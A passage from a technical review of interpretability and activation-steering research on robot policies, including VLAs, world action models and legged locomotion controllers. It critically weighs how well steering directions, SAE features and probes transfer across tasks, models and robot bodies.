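|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a set velocity | Error (m/s) | 0.322 | 0.085 | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Fly in a square formation | Relative error | 0.280 | 0.086 | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| Avoid cameras | Exposure | 3,597 | 1,151 | 99.1% | 96.5% |

Inserting the SAE's reconstruction without any edits left formation error and collisions almost unchanged, so the SAE itself did not cause the improvement. This needed checking because such reconstructions had stopped OpenVLA from working. Edits with only the additive part $c_j$ nearly matched the full edits on formation error, at 0.096, but reduced the share of collision-free episodes to 76.4%. Letting the second policy edit all 30 numbers directly was much worse, with a formation error of 0.797. Selecting features therefore made learning easier,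 at least within this training budget.

The camera task shows that a successful edit may reveal little about the base policy. The base policy was not trained with cameras and receives no information about them, but the second policy does receive this information. The second policy has learned to fly the robots by adjusting features that represent quantities such as sideways motion. Das and colleagues chose those features using substitutes such as velocity and clearance, because the activations don't directly represent the cameras.

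They also ran the formation task on small Crazyflie quadrotors without further training. The base policy, the SAE and the steering policy ran on each robot's microcontroller 100 times a second. In the flights they show, four robots stayed together where the base policy would have split them up around an obstacle, but they report no success rates for the hardware.

Fine-tuning the base policy for formation flying reduced the error only to 0.199 and lowered the share of collision-free episodes to 93.5%. Lei and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Mitra and colleagues that identifies the attention heads relevant to a task and fine-tunes only those. Better performance after such an update would support the choice of heads only if updating the same number of randomly chosen heads helped less.

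### What a successful edit proves

Of the three groups that steer towards success, Lei and colleagues report the clearest comparison with a random direction. Steering along the random direction gave 44.0% success, compared with 44.4% without steering and 66.2% with their classifiers' directions. This is good evidence that the choice of direction matters, but they tested only one random direction. The comparison is also fair only if they searched over strengths and signs for the random direction as they did for the classifiers' directions.

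In 6 of the 15 simulated tasks and both real-robot tasks, the sign that Lei and colleagues selected for the edit pushed the activations towards the classifier's failure side. Three of the four largest gains came from these tasks, including a rise in success rate from 39.3% to 90.0% for putting the soup in the basket after the objects had changed places. Lei and colleagues suggest that each direction corresponds to some factor that a policy may have too much or too little of. They also warn that a direction which predicts failure need not cause it. Their results show that these directions affect behaviour, but contradict the simple reading that steering moves the policy from a "failure" state to a "success" state.

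A robot's activations after steering don't show why its performance improved. Miao and colleagues found that steered rollouts that succeeded had activations close to those of ordinary successes, and took this as a sign that these regions of activation space are linked to task execution. But in a closed loop, a robot that is successfully carrying the mug sees the same images as in any other successful attempt, so its activations will look similar whatever caused the improvement. By contrast, Lei and colleagues found that when the robot had to put ketchup in a basket, steering moved some activations from failed rollouts into a region that only successful ones had occupied, yet the success rate stayed at 84.7%.

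An edit may also work by producing activations that never occur in normal operation. Lei and colleagues found that on some tasks the success rate rose with moderate edits and fell again with stronger ones, which would happen if strong edits took the network outside the range it was trained on. The minimum-norm controller makes the smallest edit that satisfies its limits, but a strict limit can still require a large edit. Researchers can measure how far edited activations lie from recorded ones. To test whether the policy normally uses a direction, they would also have to remove that direction from rollouts that already succeed and see whether they begin to fail.

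Side effects often show up only in another scene. Lei and colleagues applied the direction that had helped with the soup after the swap to the same instruction in a kitchen with a new background. The robot had been confusing the soup with butter in the first scene, but it confused the soup with salad dressing in the new one. Steering lowered the success rate in the new scene from about 59% to 46%.

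## How far findings carry over between tasks, architectures and robots

The direction that helped π0.5 with the soup did not carry over to a new kitchen, although the method behind it worked on most tasks. Whether a finding "transfers" therefore depends on whether researchers expect the method, the structure or the direction to carry over. A method transfers if researchers can repeat it on another task, model or robot and get a useful result. A structure transfers if the repeated analysis finds the same kind of pattern, such as a band of late layers that passes the target location to the action expert. A direction transfers if a vector from one setting has the same effect in another without refitting.

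The best evidence that a network handles two situations in the same way is that a direction found in one works unchanged in the other, but researchers can mostly run this test only within a single network. The activations of two different models usually have different lengths, and even when the lengths match, the 100th number in one model is unrelated to the 100th in the other. Researchers can therefore compare only methods and structures between architectures, unless they first learn a mapping from one model's activations to the other's.

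### Reusing a direction on another task

Many steering experiments don't show whether a direction found on one task also works on another. Häon, Lei, Zhou and their colleagues chose new neurons, classifiers or features for each task, and Jeong and colleagues used only one task.

Researchers who reused probes, feature names or matrices got mixed results. Progress probes fitted to one task scored close to zero on the other nine. Ahmed and colleagues' names for OpenVLA's SAE features held up better, in tests that included a task left out of the SAE's training data. Miao and colleagues applied their matrices to other tasks, but some of the gains they report are impossible.

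*Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (Hong, Skifstad and colleagues, 2026) provides a more systematic test on three world action models (WAMs), which predict future camera images as well as actions and usually build on a video-generation network. Cosmos-Policy generates future images and actions together in one network, while DiT4DiT and LingBot-VA have separate modules for video and actions. The researchers disturbed tasks from LIBERO's long suite by turning the camera, changing the gripper's starting position or adding noise to the images.

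For each disturbance, they recorded activations with and without it, subtracted the disturbed activations from the normal ones, and averaged the differences. For the gripper, they instead subtracted activations in failed attempts from those in successful ones. They computed the average difference on one task and then used it to steer others. The simpler of their two steering methods adds the same vector every time, as CAA does.

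The other method is a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard tool of control engineering that usually steers a machine through time. Here the network's layers take the place of time steps. Let $z_l$ be how far the activation at layer $l$ is from its target, after compression to 64 numbers, and $u_l$ the correction added there. For small deviations, each layer acts almost linearly,

$$z_{l+1}\approx A_l z_l+B_l u_l,$$

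and the regulator chooses the corrections that minimise

$$\sum_l\left(z_l^{\top}Q_l z_l+u_l^{\top}R_l u_l\right).$$

The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises large corrections. The solution has the form $u_l=-K_l z_l$, and the software can compute the matrices $K_l$ in advance.

Suppose only one layer remains, the deviation $z$ is a single number, and the regulator chooses the correction $u$ that minimizes $(z+u)^2+ru^2$. The solution is $u=-z/(1+r)$, which removes half of the deviation when $r=1$ and a tenth when $r=9$. Hong and colleagues raise the penalty $r$ during each attempt, so steering is strongest at the start and then fades. The minimum-norm controller of Buurmeijer and colleagues corrects the reading at one layer, whereas the regulator also accounts for how later layers will enlarge or shrink a correction.

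The published averages include the task that supplied the direction, but the table gives success rates, in percent, for the other tasks only.

| Model | Disturbance | Other tasks | Unsteered | Fixed vector | LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy | Camera angle | 4 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 59.2 |
| Cosmos-Policy | Gripper start | 4 | 65.0 | 62.5 | 75.8 |
| Cosmos-Policy | Image noise | 4 | 24.2 | 65.0 | 55.0 |
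| DiT4DiT | Gripper start | 3 | 69.9 | 67.8 | 73.3 |
| DiT4DiT | Image noise | 2 | 13.3 | 33.3 | 51.7 |
| LingBot-VA | Camera angle | 4 | 43.8 | 42.5 | 46.3 |
| LingBot-VA | Gripper start | 4 | 73.8 | 71.3 | 75.0 |
| LingBot-VA | Image noise | 4 | 52.5 | 33.8 | 52.5 |

The noise directions clearly transfer in Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT. The evidence for the camera and gripper directions is weaker. In Cosmos-Policy, the regulator's gains of 10 and 11 points come from 120 rollouts per condition, so each difference has a standard error of about 6 points.

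Even when a direction transfers, its effect depends on how strongly it is applied. In Cosmos-Policy with noisy images, the fixed vector gave an average success rate of 67% at the best strength, 33% at 1.5 times that strength, and 0% at double. Hong and colleagues report the best result from eight strengths, apparently choosing the strength on the same trials used to measure success, so the 65.0% in the table is somewhat inflated. This selection doesn't explain the gain, since two lower strengths also raised success above 50%.

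Hong and colleagues grouped tasks whose activations had already appeared to share a direction, and state that no single direction works for every scene and task. Their results therefore show that directions can transfer between tasks selected for their similarity, but they don't show how often two arbitrary tasks would share one. Steering the policy with each group's vector on tasks outside that group would show whether the selection was necessary.

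### Predicting which model will respond to steering

Before steering, Hong and colleagues measured how well a flat boundary separates normal from disturbed activations. They first reduced each activation to three numbers, because when activations have more dimensions than there are samples, a flat boundary can nearly always separate any two groups. They then fitted the boundary with weights $w$ and offset $b$, and scored it by the hinge loss,

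$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\;1-y_i(w^{\top}x_i+b)\big),$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for normal activations and −1 for disturbed ones. A point well inside its own side adds nothing, one that is only just on the right side adds up to 1, and one on the wrong side adds more than 1. A perfect boundary has a loss of 0, and a useless one a loss of about 1.

The loss was low for several disturbances in Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT but high in LingBot-VA, so Hong and colleagues predicted that steering would work well in the first two models and poorly in LingBot-VA. Averaged over all tasks, including those the directions came from, the better of the two methods raised success in Cosmos-Policy by 11 to 41 points, depending on the disturbance. In LingBot-VA, the regulator changed success by 3 points in either direction, and the fixed vector lowered it by 21 points when images were noisy. Across tasks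 and models, gains tended to be larger where the loss was lower.

The prediction was made in advance from recordings alone, and a strong response from LingBot-VA would have counted against it. That makes it better evidence than an explanation found afterward, because researchers can usually find some property of the activations that seems to explain why an intervention worked. A reliable prediction would also spare researchers from running rollouts at many steering strengths, which takes much more work than recording activations.

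The prediction held less clearly for DiT4DiT than for the other two models. Its success rate rose by 33 points with noisy images. With a changed gripper position, however, the fixed vector had no effect and the regulator added only 6 points, about one standard error. Three models is also a small sample, since coin tosses would predict all three results correctly one time in eight. Predictions published before the steering experiments, for models the team had not yet used, would be more convincing.

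The test also put LingBot-VA at a disadvantage because no groups of similar tasks had emerged for that model, so Hong and colleagues reused the groups from Cosmos-Policy. LingBot-VA's directions may have failed on other tasks because they came from the wrong combinations of tasks. But steering also did little on the tasks that had supplied the directions, where the regulator raised success from 65% to 70% for the camera and from 65% to 75% for the gripper, and lowered it from 85% to 70% for noise, with 20 trials each.

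LingBot-VA's robustness to noise could explain both its high loss and its lack of improvement with steering. Without steering, it succeeded in 59% of attempts with noisy images, compared with 27% for Cosmos-Policy and 16% for DiT4DiT. If noise barely changes its activations, noisy and clean activations are hard to separate and steering has little to correct. This doesn't explain the camera results, where LingBot-VA and Cosmos-Policy had almost the same success rate without steering.

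Hong and colleagues conclude that steerability depends on the architecture, but their results don't show which part of the architecture matters. DiT4DiT and LingBot-VA both have separate video and action modules, yet they responded differently to noise, so this separation can't explain the difference. The models also differ in their training, and separating the effects of architecture and training would require comparing several models of each design.

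### SAE features in VLAs and world action models

*Beyond Task Success* compares three VLAs (π0, π0.5 and X-VLA) and four WAMs without steering them. Of the WAMs, Cosmos-Policy predicts images and actions jointly, while LingBot-VA predicts images first and then derives actions from them. FastWAM and VLA-JEPA learn to predict the future during training but skip that step when the robot runs. The researchers trained separate SAEs on activations for the current image, the predicted future (if the model has one) and the action, all from or near the last layers.

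The study sorted the features into three kinds. Memorised features are specific to a few episodes, reactive features respond to what is happening now, such as a grasp, and predictive features give evidence of later states or actions. The study used the four activation statistics of Swann and colleagues, along with how closely a feature's direction matches later activations, how long the feature stays active, and how well it predicts upcoming actions. A classifier trained on 222 hand-labelled features then labelled the rest.

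On LIBERO, LingBot-VA had the highest percentage of predictive features in its future activations (53.2%), followed by VLA-JEPA (16.9%), FastWAM (7.3%) and Cosmos-Policy (5.9%). The VLAs never exceeded 1.2%. The researchers repeated the analysis for three policies on RoboTwin, whose simulated robots have two arms. The table gives percentages of active features.

| Policy | Activations | Memorised, LIBERO | Memorised, RoboTwin | Predictive, LIBERO | Predictive, RoboTwin |
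|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | Current image | 10.3 | 70.3 | 17.0 | 18.2 |
| LingBot-VA | Future | 5.0 | 62.7 | 53.2 | 27.1 |
| LingBot-VA | Action | 30.1 | 59.0 | 4.3 | 17.7 |
| FastWAM | Current image | 25.2 | 71.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| FastWAM | Future | 2.0 | 19.8 | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| FastWAM | Action | 75.9 | 62.3 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| π0.5 | Current image | 64.1 | 95.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| π0.5 | Action | 44.4 | 19.6 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

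The models rank the same by predictive features on LIBERO and RoboTwin, with LingBot-VA first and π0.5 last, but their shares of memorised features do not carry over. One reason is that the classifier rates a feature as less memorised if it is active in many episodes. LingBot-VA's average feature was active in 93% of episodes on LIBERO, where the data came from only ten tasks, and in 13% on RoboTwin, which had 50. The benchmarks also use different robots, fine-tuned models and separately fitted classifiers, so a change in the memorised share could come from any of these.

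The near absence of predictive features in VLAs partly follows from how the study defines such features. The hand-labelled set contained 18 predictive features, none from a VLA. The LIBERO classifier gave the most weight to a feature's match with later activations when labelling it predictive, but VLAs have no separate future activations for an SAE to examine. In a check on FastWAM, reversing the time order hardly lowered this match statistic, so it can't distinguish anticipating the future from resembling the past.

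The researchers also tested whether the features help predict a robot's behaviour on tasks the predictor had not trained on. Giving the predictor statistics about predictive features raised its AUROC for success by 0.060 when the features came from the future activations and by 0.112 when they came from the action activations, but lowered it by 0.028 when they came from the activations for the current image. They call this evidence associative because they did not change any features during a rollout.

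These labels did not indicate which models Hong and colleagues could steer. LingBot-VA had the most predictive features but responded least to steering. More than 80% of Cosmos-Policy's features counted as memorised, yet its noise direction still worked on four other tasks. The labels and the steering results can both be correct, because the SAEs used activations near the end of the network while the steering acted on every block. But a model with mostly memorised features can evidently still have directions that several tasks share.

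### From one body to another

Researchers could test whether a VLA's internal directions depend on the robot by finding a direction while the network drives one arm and applying it while the same network drives another. X-VLA would suit this test because its designers built it to control different robots. The steering experiments on VLAs give less direct evidence. Häon and colleagues steered OpenVLA on a simulated arm and π0-FAST on a UR5, so both the model and the arm changed. Buurmeijer and colleagues steered π0.5 in LIBERO and on DROID hardware, which both use a Franka arm. Miao and colleagues improved π0.5 on MetaWorld's simulated Sawyer arm and on a real Franka, but with new matrices for each task.

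Research on walking covers more varied robot bodies. In *SleepWalking*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent controller for a humanoid robot with no terrain sensors. During training, an extra module used the controller's shared internal layer to predict the robot's next state and the height of the ground around it. The finished controller runs without this module and never receives its estimates.

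Pan and colleagues then fitted linear probes to the layers between the shared layer and the output. The table gives $R^2$ at the second hidden layer, just before the output, in simulated environments not used for fitting. One column is for the true value, and the other is for the extra module's estimate of it.

| Quantity | True value | Module's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity of the body | 0.76 | 0.88 |
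| Turning rate of the body | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Joint speeds | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Slope ahead | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Height of the surrounding ground | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The true height is harder to read because the robot must infer the ground from contact. When the humanoid first hit a stair, the estimated slope was 0.175 radians and the true slope was about 0.3. The estimate overshot to more than 0.5 within half a second and approached the true slope only after the first step was supporting the foot.

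The estimate is computed from the shared layer, so its high score shows that the next two layers preserve this information, even though those layers received no training signal from the extra module. Layers with random weights might also preserve much of it. When Pan and colleagues removed both prediction targets from training, the controller learned to handle only easier terrain. This shows that the extra training helps, but it doesn't show how the finished network uses what it learned.

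The same training design produced a controller for the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot. Pan and colleagues show the humanoid going up and down six steps and the Go1 going up and down three. The method transferred between the robots, but each robot has its own network with its own inputs and outputs.

A single network trained on many bodies allows a closer comparison. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) describes a policy trained on 817 simulated robots from a collection of 1,012 humanoids, quadrupeds and hexapods. The policy also controlled two real robots that were not in the training set, a Unitree Go2 and, less well, an H1 humanoid. For each robot in the collection, the researchers plotted the activation from which the policy computes its joint commands. The points clustered by body type, then within each type by the number of knee joints, with finer groups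 inside those clusters. Patterns shared between body types were less clear.

The plots use t-SNE, which arranges points on a plane so that neighbours in activation space stay neighbours. If $p_{ij}$ is high for two activations that are close together and $q_{ij}$ is high for two points that are close on the plane, t-SNE minimises

$$\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

t-SNE heavily penalises separating two neighbours because their $p_{ij}$ is large. For two distant activations, $p_{ij}$ is almost zero, so their distance on the plane hardly matters. The sizes of clusters and the gaps between them therefore carry little information, so the plot can't show whether hexapods are closer to quadrupeds than to humanoids. At some settings, t-SNE produces clumps from random data.

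A simpler explanation is that the clusters reflect the policy's input, which describes every joint and so indicates what kind of body the policy controls. An untrained network with the same inputs might produce similar clusters, and a plot of that network would be an easy way to check.

The plotted activation vector has the same number of dimensions for every body, so researchers could find the direction along which it changes with walking speed in quadrupeds, add that direction to a hexapod's activation, and see whether the hexapod speeds up. If it did, the policy would be using a shared representation of speed, which clusters alone can't establish.

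### Which findings have more than one test

The table lists the main findings with the range of models, tasks and bodies behind each.

| Finding | Models | Tasks and bodies | What carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes recover the gripper's position | π0, π0-FAST, π0.5, OpenVLA | LIBERO, DROID, BridgeData V2 | The structure: $R^2$ of at least 0.81, with new probes each time |
| Linear probes recover task progress | PaliGemma, π0, π0.5 | Ten VLABench tasks | The structure; probes fitted to one task fail on others |
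| Named SAE features control movement | OpenVLA, π0.5 | LIBERO, other simulated tasks | The named direction in OpenVLA, the opposite one in π0.5 |
| SAEs trained on averaged tokens break the policy | π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA, X-VLA, GR00T N1.5 | LIBERO | Severe in the first two, absent in the others |
| A few late layers pass on the target location | π0.5, MolmoBot, MolmoAct2, NEO-VLA | DROID scenes, LIBERO | Clear in the first two, weaker in MolmoAct2; early layers matter more in NEO-VLA |
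| Policies need the instruction when the image leaves the goal open | π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA, GR00T N1.5 | LIBERO's goal suite | All four succeed in at most 12% of attempts without it |
| Neurons labelled with words change movement | OpenVLA, π0-FAST | LIBERO, two tasks on a UR5 | Mixed: "low" and "slow" worked on the UR5, "high" and "fast" did not |
| Steering towards successful rollouts helps | π0.5, π0-FAST, GR00T N1.5, Diffusion Policy | LIBERO, MetaWorld, RoboCasa, DROID | The method, but a variant did much less in another group's tests |
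| One task's direction protects others from disturbances | Cosmos-Policy, DiT4DiT, LingBot-VA | LIBERO's long suite | Clear for noise in the first two, absent in LingBot-VA |
| WAMs have more predictive features than VLAs | Seven policies, three of them on both benchmarks | LIBERO, RoboTwin | The ranking, but not the memorised shares |
| Robots walk without a working recurrent state | Two controllers | ANYmal | Both kept walking |
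| Controllers respond in more directions in swing than in stance | 15 SimBa and 15 plain controllers | Spot | Clear in SimBa, slight in plain networks |
| Terrain is readable in a blind controller | One controller | Humanoid | The training method also worked on a Go1 |
| Activations cluster by body type | One policy | 1,012 simulated bodies | Clusters within one network; no direction tested |

LIBERO appears in nine of the ten rows on manipulation, and π0.5 in eight. If LIBERO's fixed layouts encourage policies to store paths, several of these findings could share a bias. Most rollouts were also in simulation.

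The name π0.5 also covers several networks that researchers fine-tuned on different data from the same starting weights. Their activations therefore probably still correspond to some extent. An easy test would be to apply a direction found in the DROID version to the LIBERO version and check whether it has the same effect.

Comparing walking controllers with VLAs is harder because the two groups of studies use almost no common measures. Studies of walking controllers report fixed points, tangling and effective rank, while studies of VLAs report the variance that an SAE explains or the change in success after a patch. Some of the difference is unavoidable, since a fixed point requires a state that the network carries from one step to the next, which OpenVLA lacks. Both groups report $R^2$ for linear probes, but a score of 0.54 for ground that a robot can't see isn't comparable with 0.81 for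 a gripper in view of the camera.

Other methods could work for both small controllers and large policies such as π0.5. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can handle small controllers, as Das and colleagues showed with quadrotors. Researchers could also apply Rush and colleagues' freezing method to π0.5 by holding SAE features in its action expert at their average over a rollout. This would probably disturb the network less than setting the features to zero.
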